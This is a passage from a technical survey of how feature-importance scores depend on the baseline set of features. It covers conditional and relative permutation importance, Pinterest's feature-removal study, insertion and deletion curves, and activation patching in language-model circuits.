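3. Shuffle the residuals across rows and add them to the predictions. This gives each row a new value of j that fits its other features.
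4. Run the original model on the altered data and record the rise in loss.

The method is valid if j is a function of the other features plus noise independent of them, and the model in step 1 estimates that function well. Features with a joint normal distribution meet the first condition, but others may not. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* gives the example of two features between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, some of whose new values fall outside that range. The paper's remedy is to convert each feature to a normal scale by its ranks, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert back. This reproduces the original distribution exactly if the converted features are jointly normal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are more sceptical of such assumptions and cite evidence that they perform poorly in practice because the covariances are hard to estimate.

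The conditional score can detect features that add nothing to the others even when the sampler is imperfect. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the score of such a feature tends to 0 if either the sampler is accurate or the model has learned to ignore the feature, a property they call double robustness. LOCO lacks this property because it subtracts the errors of two separately fitted models, and these errors may not cancel. In linear regression with normal features, the conditional score's bias for an irrelevant feature shrinks as 1/n², where n is the number of training observations, while LOCO's shrinks as 1/n.

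The same advantage appeared in a simulation with 50 correlated features and a target built from products that switch on and off with the sign of another feature. Scores that required refitting varied more for irrelevant features. The guarantee doesn't cover relevant features, however, so a poor sampler can still bias their scores.

### Conditioning on a chosen set

PFI draws the perturbed feature without regard to the other features, and CFI draws it conditional on all of them. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) introduces RFI, which replaces feature j with a draw conditional on a chosen set G and measures the rise in the original model's loss. RFI equals PFI when G is empty and CFI when G contains all the other features.

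G determines only how much information about j its replacement retains. It is not the baseline set, which always contains every feature except j because those features keep their true values throughout. In the A-only model, A has an RFI of 8 relative to the empty set and to {D}, but 0 relative to {A′}, because A′ determines A's exact value.

Comparing two choices of G can show where a feature's importance comes from. If adding variables N to G changes the score of j, then j and N must be dependent given G. König and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the target. X₁ also influences the target through X₄. A fitted linear model uses only X₃ and X₄, so X₁ and X₂ have a PFI of 0. The equations of the simulation imply these scores for X₃:

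| Conditioning set G | RFI of X₃ |
|---|---|
| empty | 4.2 |
| X₁ | 2.2 |
| X₂ | 0.2 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.2 |

About half of the importance of X₃ therefore depends on information it shares with X₁. Once G contains X₂, adding X₁ doesn't change the score of X₃, because X₁ affects X₃ only through X₂. Adding X₁ does lower the score of X₄. This could matter in an audit for discrimination where X₁ is a protected attribute and X₂ is a legitimate reason for treating people differently, because X₂ accounts for the influence of X₁ through X₃ but not through X₄.

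G can also include variables that are not inputs to the model. In another simulation, a hidden variable influences both a feature and the target. The feature has a positive PFI, but its RFI vanishes when G contains the hidden variable, because that variable was the only link between the two. The R package xplainfi by Burk and colleagues implements RFI for any set of features.

A small G makes unrealistic rows more likely when features are dependent. König and colleagues nevertheless see some value in such rows, because they reveal more about how the model works, which is useful for judging its safety.

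### Tracing information into the model

RFI measures the importance of a feature that G does not explain. The DEDACT framework adds two measures of the importance that a variable does explain. Both restore a feature only partially.

"DI from", written DI(K | B ← J), is a variant of the direct importance of the features K over the baseline B in which the analyst fills in K with draws conditional on J instead of restoring its true values. The score equals the full direct importance of K if J determines K completely, and 0 if J is unrelated to K.

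"AI via", written AI(J | C → K), splits associative importance by the features through which information enters the model. The analyst uses J to update only the features in K and samples the other inputs conditional on C alone. The score measures how much of the information in J enters through K.

König and colleagues illustrate both with a simulated test for prostate cancer. The training labels come from past diagnoses that relied wrongly on prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a substance measured in blood. To avoid this bias, the developers leave PSA out and train the model on a biomarker and how much each patient cycles. But studies suggest that cycling raises PSA levels, so the model uses cycling as a stand-in for PSA. "AI via" shows that the information from PSA enters through cycling. "DI from" shows that PSA can account for all of the PFI of cycling, which suggests removing cycling from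 the model. PFI alone would have shown only that the model relies on cycling, while AI alone would have shown only that the prediction carries information about PSA.

The parts of a feature's importance that enter via different routes need not add up to its total importance. With one draw per row, the associative importance of A′ in the split model is 8, but the parts that enter via A and via A′ are 6 each, because whichever coin the analyst updates first closes most of the gap. Shapley values over the routes would give 4 to each, but would require many more calculations.

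Both calculations also create rows in which A and A′ disagree. König and colleagues acknowledge that partial restoration can bring back extrapolation in this way, even with conditional draws. They tested the framework on simulated data with linear relationships and normal noise, where conditional distributions are easy to estimate, so its accuracy on more complicated data is still an open question.

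### Explaining the model or the data

Researchers disagree about whether an importance score should describe the model or the data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes marginal draws as "true to the model" and conditional draws as "true to the data", terms it takes from a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues. In the coin models, if the sensor that records A starts to return random values, the error rises by 8 for the A-only model and by 2 for the split model. Scores from marginal draws predict this difference, while scores from conditional draws are identical for the two models. But a scientist who wants to know which coins carry information about Y does not care how one model divides its weight between two copies.

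*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* firmly rejects marginal draws and calls methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed. Its examples of impossible data include retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The objection is strongest when an analyst presents a score as a fact about the world, and weaker when the analyst wants to know how a model would react to corrupted inputs, which can also be unrealistic.

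*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a drawback of each approach. Marginal draws produce combinations of features that never arise in practice, and conditional draws inherit the errors of whatever method estimates the distribution. The paper also considers users who have a model's predictions but can't run the model. They can't test how it responds to altered inputs, so they can only explain it from the data.

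Even people who want to explain the data disagree about what deserves credit. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose that a feature should score 0 exactly when it is independent of the target given all the other features. They object to Shapley values with conditional draws because these break that rule. In their example, the target is a multiple of X₀, and X₁ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with X₀. X₁ alone explains 36% of the variance and adds nothing once X₀ is known, so its exact Shapley value is 18% of the total. For someone searching for the features a disease depends on, this would be a false discovery.

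The rule favours the last position and would give 0 to both A and A′. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing duplicates beforehand. They accept that the treatment of overlapping features depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house provide much of the same information about its price. Discounting both makes sense for measuring unique contributions, but less so for finding useful predictors.

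The choice of draws can noticeably change a ranking. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* compared marginal draws with draws from the 20, 50 or 200 most similar rows, for 20 individual predictions per data set. On census, bicycle and California housing data, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was between 0.47 and 0.70. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 72% of their top three features. Strongly correlated features, such as longitude and latitude, changed the most. In a simulation with correlated features, marginal draws were better at finding the pair that interacted, so realistic inputs do not guarantee a more accurate answer about the model.

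If all features are independent, marginal and conditional draws are the same, and this dispute disappears. The choice of baseline set still matters. *Null importance* (2026) shows that even when features are independent, a feature can be irrelevant to the target by itself but relevant given all the others, as coin B is. Under independence, a feature that adds nothing to the others is also irrelevant by itself.

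## Testing how far a ranking depends on the baseline

An analyst with real data has to compute the scores over several baseline sets to find out which features change rank with the baseline set. Scores also change with the random values that replace perturbed features, the rows used for evaluation, and each new fit of the model, so a change in rank may not come from the baseline set.

### A test procedure

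1. Fix the model, the evaluation rows, the loss and the method of filling in perturbed features, so that only the baseline set changes.
2. Score every feature in isolation and last.
3. Draw ten random orders and add the reverse of each. Restore the features in all 20 orders, and record each feature's gain and position.
4. Run the same orders again with new fill-in values, then again with a fresh sample of evaluation rows.

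Step 2 covers first and last place separately because a random order seldom puts a given feature in either. With 12 features, a given feature comes first in one order out of 12 on average, or fewer than two out of 20. Reversing each order keeps the test balanced, because a feature that comes third in one order comes tenth in its reverse and is tested over both a small baseline and a large one.

Four numbers summarise the result:

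- The rank correlation between two sets of scores, such as those in isolation and last. Spearman's version is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- The top-k overlap, which is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common. Two random rankings of p features share k/p of their top k on average, so an overlap of 42% in the top five of 12 features is no better than chance.
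- The share of gains whose sign differs from the sign of the feature's last score. This applies only to a fixed model, because gains under v are never negative.
- Each feature's spread, meaning the standard deviation of its gains across orders.

For the coins, the rankings at the two ends have a rank correlation of −0.91 and share no coin in their top two. The spread is 2 for A and A′, 0.5 for B and C, and 0 for D, so only D's score can be quoted without stating its baseline set.

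Ranking features by their gains within one order is a mistake because the first feature is restored to an empty baseline and the last to a baseline that already contains all the others. It is fairer to average each feature's gains separately over the first and second halves of the positions, rank the features by each average, and correlate the two rankings.

Rank correlations can also be misleading. If most features are irrelevant, any sensible score ranks them at the bottom, so the correlation is high even if the top features change places. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave irrelevant features out of their correlations for this reason. But when features are truly equal in importance, noise puts them in an arbitrary order, which lowers the correlation.

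### Separating the baseline from noise

Suppose an analyst runs every order R times with new random draws. The repeats of one order share the same baseline sets, so they differ only through noise. Averaging over the repeats leaves some of that noise in each order's result, which the analyst can subtract:

variance due to the baseline = variance of the order averages − (variance between repeats) / R.

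For example, suppose each order is run twice, repeats of the same order have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the order averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance due to the baseline is then 0.0025 − 0.0016/2 = 0.0017, which is a standard deviation of about 0.041. If this variance is near zero or negative, any effect of the baseline can't be distinguished from noise in this test.

Repeats on the same rows show only the noise from the random draws, not how much the scores would change with other rows, so step 4 also uses a fresh sample. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of using computing time. FORTE is a system at Pinterest that looks for inputs its recommendation models can do without. One of its performance measures is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

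Their argument about noise starts with two of n rows swapping their values of a feature. Only those two rows get new predictions, so at most 2n comparisons between a positive and a negative example can change. If both kinds of example are common, the total number of comparisons grows with n², so one swap moves the AUC by at most a constant multiple of 1/n. The variance between complete shuffles then shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Ten times as many rows should therefore reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about √10 ≈ 3.16. In tests on 381 feature groups, the median reduction was between 2.58 and 3.16, depending on the outcome and the performance measure.

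One shuffle of 150,000 rows takes as many predictions as ten shuffles of 15,000. The ranking from the single large shuffle was closer to a reference ranking from 1.5 million rows, with a rank correlation 0.11 to 0.28 higher. At 150,000 rows, a single shuffle had a median rank correlation of 0.907 to 0.959 with the average of nine others. Arun and colleagues conclude that using more rows is usually a better use of computing time than repeating the shuffle. They note that the reference was itself a single shuffle and that the evidence concerns rankings, not the accuracy of individual scores.

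Formal tests can help decide whether the top of a ranking is reliable. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test whether the K highest-ranked features, and optionally their order, are correct despite the randomness of sampling. They also give two algorithms that identify the top K with a bounded error rate. They tried the methods on SHAP, which computes Shapley values for single predictions, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. In *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) object that such tests assume the scores are normally distributed and independent, which is rarely true when features are correlated.

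Chen and colleagues propose RAMPART instead. It draws many small random samples of rows and features, ranks the features in each sample, averages the ranks, drops the lower half of the features, and repeats. They prove that it finds the correct top k features with high probability under certain assumptions, one of which is that a small sample puts any two features in the right order more than half the time.

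But sampling features also changes the baseline set. Suppose the score is LOCO and each sample contains three of the five coins. A and D appear together in three samples, and D ranks above A only in the one that includes A′. More sampling would therefore make the average ranking very stable, with A above D, even though LOCO on all five coins gives D a score of 1 and A a score of 0.

### Orders of removal at Pinterest

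Arun and colleagues also tested how much scores depend on the state of the other features. Their score for a feature group G is

100 × (performance with G perturbed − performance with all features intact) / (performance with all features intact),

for measures where higher is better. The sign is the opposite of the usual one for PFI. A negative score means that the model relies on the group, and a positive one means that it does better with the group perturbed, so the group is a candidate for removal. They use "baseline" for the intact condition and, in later stages, for the model already in production.

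The study used 1.5 million examples and a model that predicts several user actions, including "closeups", in which a user opens an image to see it larger. It covered 189 feature groups whose individual scores for closeup AUC were zero or positive. Like PFI, each individual score measures a group's importance when that group is restored last.

The 189 individual scores added up to 6.554%, but perturbing all the groups together raised AUC by only 3.084%. When Arun and colleagues perturbed the groups one after another, starting with the least important, the gain peaked at 3.899% after 64 groups, then fell as they perturbed the rest. Of the 176 nonzero steps, 68 lowered AUC, which means the model had come to rely on groups that looked removable when perturbed alone.

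They then averaged each group's effect over 20 orders: ten random orders and their reverses. This pairing reduced the variance of the estimates by 83% to 90% compared with independent orders. The averages added up to 3.079%, with a standard error of 0.008%. On average, a group raised AUC by 0.0327% if it was among the first 38 perturbed, but by only 0.0030% if it was among the last 38. Because of the reverse pairs, each group was among the first 38 as often as it was among the last 38, so the decline is due to position rather than which groups came early.

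Individual effects were much less certain than the total. Of the 176 groups with a positive individual score, only 53 had a positive effect in all 20 orders. Across all groups and orders, 70.9% of the effects were positive, an average of 14.2 of 20 orders per group, compared with the 10 expected if the signs were random.

Some of the sign changes must be noise, because every order also used new shuffles. The standard error of the total implies that a single measurement of the full set varies by about 0.036%, which is more than the average effect of a group even in the early positions. Much of this variation cancels within an order, where successive steps share the same shuffled data, but the 70.9% still reflects both order and shuffling noise. There is also a selection effect, because the study included only groups whose individual scores were not negative on the same examples, and some scores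 close to zero would have passed by luck.

Averaging over orders mostly preserved the top of the individual ranking. Most disagreements were in the tail, where groups' scores changed sign. A run with ten orders had a rank correlation of 0.975 with the 20-order ranking and shared 95% of its top 20. Twenty orders were therefore enough for a rough ranking but not for deciding which groups to remove, because that decision depends on the sign of the score.

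Part of the uncertainty comes from information that enters the model in more than one place. One embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item, scored +0.080% in one input slot and −0.050% in another, and only the joint effect of the two slots is well defined. The choice of outcome made a larger difference. Perturbing all 189 groups improved AUC for both closeups and clickthroughs, but it lowered clickthrough PR-AUC, which puts more weight on rare positive examples, by 3.769%.

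The study also covers only part of the range of baseline sets, because features outside the 189 groups kept their true values throughout. Even the smallest baseline set contained all of these features, so no score measures a group in isolation.

### What retraining and online tests showed

Arun and colleagues tried removing only some of the 189 groups. For this model, they combined importance scores over time with costs and chose eight features whose scores were not negative on PR-AUC for any outcome. A model retrained without these features performed almost the same offline. In a three-week test against the production model on live traffic, it showed no statistically significant loss in closeups, clickthroughs or saved images. Pinterest launched the smaller model, which had 29.9% fewer trainable parameters.

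The second case was a model with 111 features that predicts how relevant an image is to a search. Arun and colleagues tested three nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 features for removal. All three sets looked harmless to remove, both when they perturbed the features together and when they retrained the model, which changed accuracy by at most 0.0011. Online, removing 59 features harmed a secondary measure, so Pinterest removed 48.

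These results support testing features jointly and show that offline tests can miss a problem even with retraining. Pinterest ran no online test of feature sets chosen from individual scores alone, so it's unclear how much the joint test helped.

### Comparing three targets in simulated data

For their simulated data, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen calculated each feature's exact score when restored alone and when restored last, and its exact Shapley value. They compared these with estimates from LOCI, LOCO and SAGE. The models were two tabular foundation models, three kinds of boosted trees, and an elastic net, which is a linear regression that keeps coefficients small. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that use the labelled rows as context instead of fitting new parameters.

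The simulated features were normally distributed and had different roles. Signals affected the target directly, while the two features in a redundant pair affected it only through their average. A proxy was correlated with a signal but did not itself affect the target, and a null feature was unrelated to the target and to all other features. The simulations varied the number of features (10 or 50), the number of training rows (200 or 1,000), the correlation within pairs (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the form of the target.

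The study's formulas show how the true scores depend on the baseline. The table gives these scores for ten features and a correlation of 0.9. The nonlinear target squares the average of the redundant pair and applies a sine function to the signal.

| Target | Feature | In isolation | Last | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | signal with a proxy | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Linear | each of the redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
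| Linear | proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Nonlinear | signal with a proxy | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Nonlinear | each of the redundant pair | 1.63 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Nonlinear | proxy | 0.23 | 0 | 0.12 |

With the linear target, the baseline changes the sizes of the scores but not their order. The redundant features in the nonlinear case rank above the signal when restored in isolation and below it when restored last. The correlations are the same in both cases, but a linear simulation like this one could suggest that the baseline hardly affects rankings.

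For the nonlinear target, these were the average rank correlations between estimated and true scores:

| Model | In isolation | Last | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Boosted trees | 0.81 to 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.79 to 0.82 |
| Elastic net | −0.03 | 0.21 | −0.04 |

The foundation models had a clear advantage in isolation, a smaller one for last scores, and none for Shapley values. The advantage in isolation may partly come from the boosted trees' reused settings, described earlier. There were exceptions. For example, boosted trees identified the features with positive last scores better than either foundation model when there were 50 features, 1,000 rows, a correlation of 0.9 and a target made only of products.

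The Shapley results are the least certain. They cover only the simulations with ten features, six of which were null, so each rank correlation compares just four features. SAGE also had the advantage of drawing its fill-in values from the true conditional distribution. A ranking that passes the baseline test can still be wrong if the model is poor. The elastic net can't represent most of the nonlinear target, so its scores were nearly unrelated to the true ones over any baseline.

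### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers who explain image classifiers often judge a ranking of pixels by two curves. For an insertion curve, they mask every pixel, then track the classifier's output as they restore the pixels from highest-ranked to lowest. A larger area under this curve indicates a better ranking. For a deletion curve, they usually start with the complete image and mask the highest-ranked pixels first, so a smaller area is better.

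Insertion therefore tests the top features over small baselines, and deletion tests them over large ones. The coin example shows how this can lead to different rankings. Each area below is the average of v over the five steps.

| Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, coin B, C, A′ | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| A, A′, D, coin B, C | 4.8 | 1.8 |

The upper ranking has the best possible insertion area, and the lower one has the best possible deletion area. A′ should be last for insertion because it adds nothing once A is in place, but next to A for deletion because the information they share disappears only when both are gone.

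In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce rankings that optimise the area directly. For each training image, their method, Ra-NEM, chooses a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, and adjusts the ranking to make the classifier's original answer more probable. They prove that the ranking with the largest area contains the best set of every size, provided that each best set contains the next smaller one. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models. It fails for deletion in the coin example, where the most damaging single coin to remove is B, C or D, but the most damaging pair is A and A′.

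Unlike the usual formula, their formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, which traces the insertion curve backwards, and subtracts the output from 1. If both curves use the same masking, their areas add up to 1, so the ranking that scores better on one always scores better on the other. With this definition, any disagreement comes from the reference value, not from the baseline set.

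Møller and colleagues tested nine methods on four classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet images. They masked pixels by blurring them for insertion and setting them to zero for deletion, and scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, and was best on three classifiers but fifth on the other. On one classifier, they also compared three kinds of masking. Ra-NEM's score ranged from 0.261 with blurring to 0.466 with zeros, but it stayed ahead of the two other methods compared. This check is narrower than the one by Picard and colleagues, who found that the ranking of methods changed with the choice of replacement.

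A method trained on a measure should do well on it, so the result is weak evidence about whether insertion and deletion curves are good measures. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, cite earlier work showing that such optimisation can find sequences of changes that greatly change the output without reflecting how the model works. But Møller and colleagues also found that Ra-NEM had advantages on other measures. On one classifier, for example, masking 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE, an established method.

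Both curves have counterparts that retrain the model. ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new model without the highest-ranked features, and the ranking scores better the more accuracy falls. KEAR (keep and retrain) trains a new model on only those features, so a smaller loss of accuracy is better. Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR sets an unrealistic standard, because it requires a ranking to find every useful feature, including redundant ones that the original model never used.

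Cai and colleagues also identify a problem with the signs of scores. Some explanation methods give negative scores to features that support another class, even when these features are highly informative. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves these informative features in the data used to retrain the model. In one test with 90% of the features removed, the model retrained under KEAR was over 20% more accurate than the one retrained under ROAR. When they ranked features by absolute value instead, removal lowered accuracy as expected, to 6% below random removal.

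### The claim that no ranking can satisfy three conditions

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of collinear features, meaning strongly correlated ones, can be faithful, stable and complete. They define the terms as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
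- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j scores higher in one possible model and k scores higher in another. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say j, and a stable ranking must then put j first for every model. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to the model in which k scores higher.

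The models 2A + BC + D and 2A′ + BC + D both meet the assumption and make identical predictions on real data, but PFI gives A a score of 8 and A′ a score of 0 in the first model, and the reverse in the second. If training picks one of these models at random, which feature scores higher is also random. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable scores of this kind in 68% of them.

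The proof is valid, but it depends on the Rashomon property, which correlation alone does not guarantee. Caraker and colleagues name two exceptions for correlated features: a procedure that always produces the same model, and one with a built-in preference for certain features. They argue that any other standard procedure has the property if it treats the features symmetrically. One step in this argument is that two features almost never tie, and they acknowledge that their proof of it is informal. Their model of boosted trees contradicts this step, since two features in a group of m tie in a fraction (m − 2)/m of models. The Rashomon property still holds there, because each feature leads in some models.

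Their estimates of how unequal the scores become are less reliable than the theorem. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9 between two features, their basic formula predicts that the leading feature is used 5.26 times as often as the other, but they measured ratios between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. They checked their proofs by computer, which confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

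The theorem also applies only to scores that differ between models. The exact value function v gives A and A′ the same score over corresponding baselines, whichever model an analyst fits. A fixed ranking that puts A first is then faithful by the definition above, because neither feature scores higher than the other. Caraker and colleagues state that switching to conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem when features have equal causal effects. This is plausible for estimated scores, since noise breaks the tie differently in each fit.

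By "stable" they mean that a ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, not when the baseline set changes. The same short proof would work with baseline sets in place of models. Feature A ranks above feature D in isolation and below it when restored last, so no complete ranking can be faithful to both baselines. This conclusion adds nothing beyond the reversal itself and gives no reason to expect one in other data.

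Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which averages the scores of at least 25 models and reports a tie when the difference between two features' scores is small relative to its standard error. This deals with the arbitrary choice between A and A′. It would not resolve the conflict between A and D, because every well-fitted set of models gives the same two conflicting rankings when the analyst refits for each baseline. Averaging would only estimate each ranking more precisely.

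## The same choice inside a neural network

The features so far have been a model's inputs, but researchers score a neural network's internal components in a similar way, and those rankings also depend on the baseline set. In a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, a component might be a whole layer or a single attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another. A component's activation is the list of numbers it outputs for a given text. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another and measure how the final output changes.

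Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the network on both prompts and save the activations.
3. Run it again on one of the prompts, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the other prompt.
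4. Record the change in output. A common measure is the logit difference, here the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", before it converts scores into probabilities.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Step 3 can go in either direction. Y(S) is the output when the components in S have their clean activations and all others have corrupted ones.

- Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. The score of component j is Y(j) − Y(none), so j is restored in isolation.
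- Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. The score is Y(all) − Y(all except j), so j is restored last.

Because the network stays fixed, noising is closer to PFI than to LOCO. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Noising is more common. For example, *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for models that score answers, and the library offers both directions but uses noising by default.

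### Where the comparison with features is loose

Restoring an early component of a network also changes the later components that depend on it, whereas restoring the true temperature in a row of the bicycle data leaves that row's humidity unchanged. Components outside the baseline set, which lists only the activations that the analyst has restored, may therefore carry clean information too.

Restoring a late component also restores the effects of the earlier components that feed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head and both words are still corrupted, because the neuron's clean activation already includes their contributions. Denoising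 the head alone does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising detects the head, the neuron and both words.

The corrupted run isn't a strictly empty baseline either, since both prompts in the Colosseum example are English sentences about a landmark's location. The scores identify only the components that handle the difference between the prompts. A component that responds only to the language of the sentence has the same activation in both runs, so it scores 0 in either direction, even if the model needs it to produce the answer.

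### Two components with outputs of 0 and 1

Suppose the output depends on two components, P and Q, and neither affects the other. Each is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output is either their AND, which is 1 only if both are 1, or their OR, which is 1 if at least one is 1.

| Components with clean activations | Output with AND | Output with OR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 0 | 1 |
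| Q only | 0 | 1 |
| P and Q | 1 | 1 |

With AND, denoising either component alone gives a score of 0 − 0 = 0, and noising either alone gives 1 − 0 = 1. With OR, denoising either alone gives 1 − 0 = 1, and noising either alone gives 1 − 1 = 0. The AND components behave like coins B and C, and the OR components behave like A and A′. The Shapley value is ½ for each component in both cases, so you need the separate denoising and noising scores to distinguish AND from OR.

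In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third case, the ADDER, in which contributions sum. If P contributes 1 and Q contributes 1.5, each has the same score in both directions, like coin D. This agreement also depends on the output measure. Components add to the logit difference almost linearly, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Denoising and noising can therefore give a component different scores when the measure is probability, even if the component acts independently.

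### Backup heads

The best-known case of redundancy inside a language model is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the indirect object. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's.

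Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three by replacing their activations with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout and named them backup name movers.

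They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated (disabled) one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70%, so noising would still show about 30% of the original component's effect.

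Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a component and its backup as an OR gate. This fits the main component, but not a backup that is active only when the main one fails. Suppose the backup, Q, is 1 only if the prompt contains the necessary information and the main component, P, is 0. Q is then 0 in the clean run because P is active, and 0 in the corrupted run because the information is missing. Copying Q's activation from one run to the other therefore changes nothing.

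| Case | Denoise P | Noise P | Denoise Q | Noise Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P with a dormant backup Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the analyst first corrupts P in the clean run, Q switches on, and corrupting Q as well lowers the output from 1 to 0. So Q scores 1 over this third baseline set, but 0 over the other two. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if the analyst measures each component only in the intact network.

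### Circuits that are faithful but incomplete

Researchers use patching scores to assemble a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the indirect-object task. It was fairly faithful, keeping 87% of the logit difference when they knocked out every other head.

Faithfulness alone can't show whether a circuit is complete. In the OR example, a circuit that contains only P is perfectly faithful, because P alone gives an output of 1. But if the analyst then knocks out P, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the full network's stays at 1. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete if it performs similarly to the full model when any subset of the circuit's components is knocked out of both. Their own circuit passed this test for random subsets and whole classes of heads, but failed it for the worst subsets they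 found by searching, where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the direction of patching. Many methods for finding circuits test the connections between components by noising, so they find the connections into AND and ADDER gates but miss some of those into OR gates. Suppose an OR gate has two incoming connections, P and Q. A method that removes connections one at a time finds only one of them. It corrupts P first, which has no effect, so it leaves P corrupted. When it tests Q, the baseline set no longer contains P, so Q appears essential. If it tested Q first, it would find P instead.

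To fix this, they run each search in both directions. They label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, many ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND or OR.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with three tasks, three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined search harmed the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising. Repeated searches with different random seeds also agreed more closely. For 5,000-connection circuits in the indirect-object task, the search method whose results varied most between seeds produced circuits that differed by about 510 fewer connections on average. But the combined circuits were about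 as faithful as those from noising, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

The labels also seem to correspond to the heads' functions. In the indirect-object task, AND gates mostly received connections from heads with different functions, while OR gates received them from heads with the same function.

### How much the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, scored every attention head in both directions, in several models and on up to five tasks. For any component, the noising score minus the denoising score equals

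Y(all) − Y(j) − Y(all except j) + Y(none).

They call this the interaction effect. It has the same form as the cooperative impact Ψ, with the network's output in place of v. For input features, Ψ reflects both interactions and dependence in the data. Here the analyst sets the activations directly, so the effect comes only from the function that turns them into the output. It is zero if that function is linear over the range between the clean and corrupted activations. Otherwise it tends to grow with the difference between them.

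The choice of prompts affects how well the two rankings agree. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task whose prompts differ in a single word. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when three unrelated names were used. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

Rankings can agree closely and still be wrong. Noising with swapped names would leave all four induction heads, a known class, out of the top 26, whereas noising with unrelated names ranks one of them second. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so patching can't reveal heads that detect the repetition.

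With unrelated names, each direction misses different heads:

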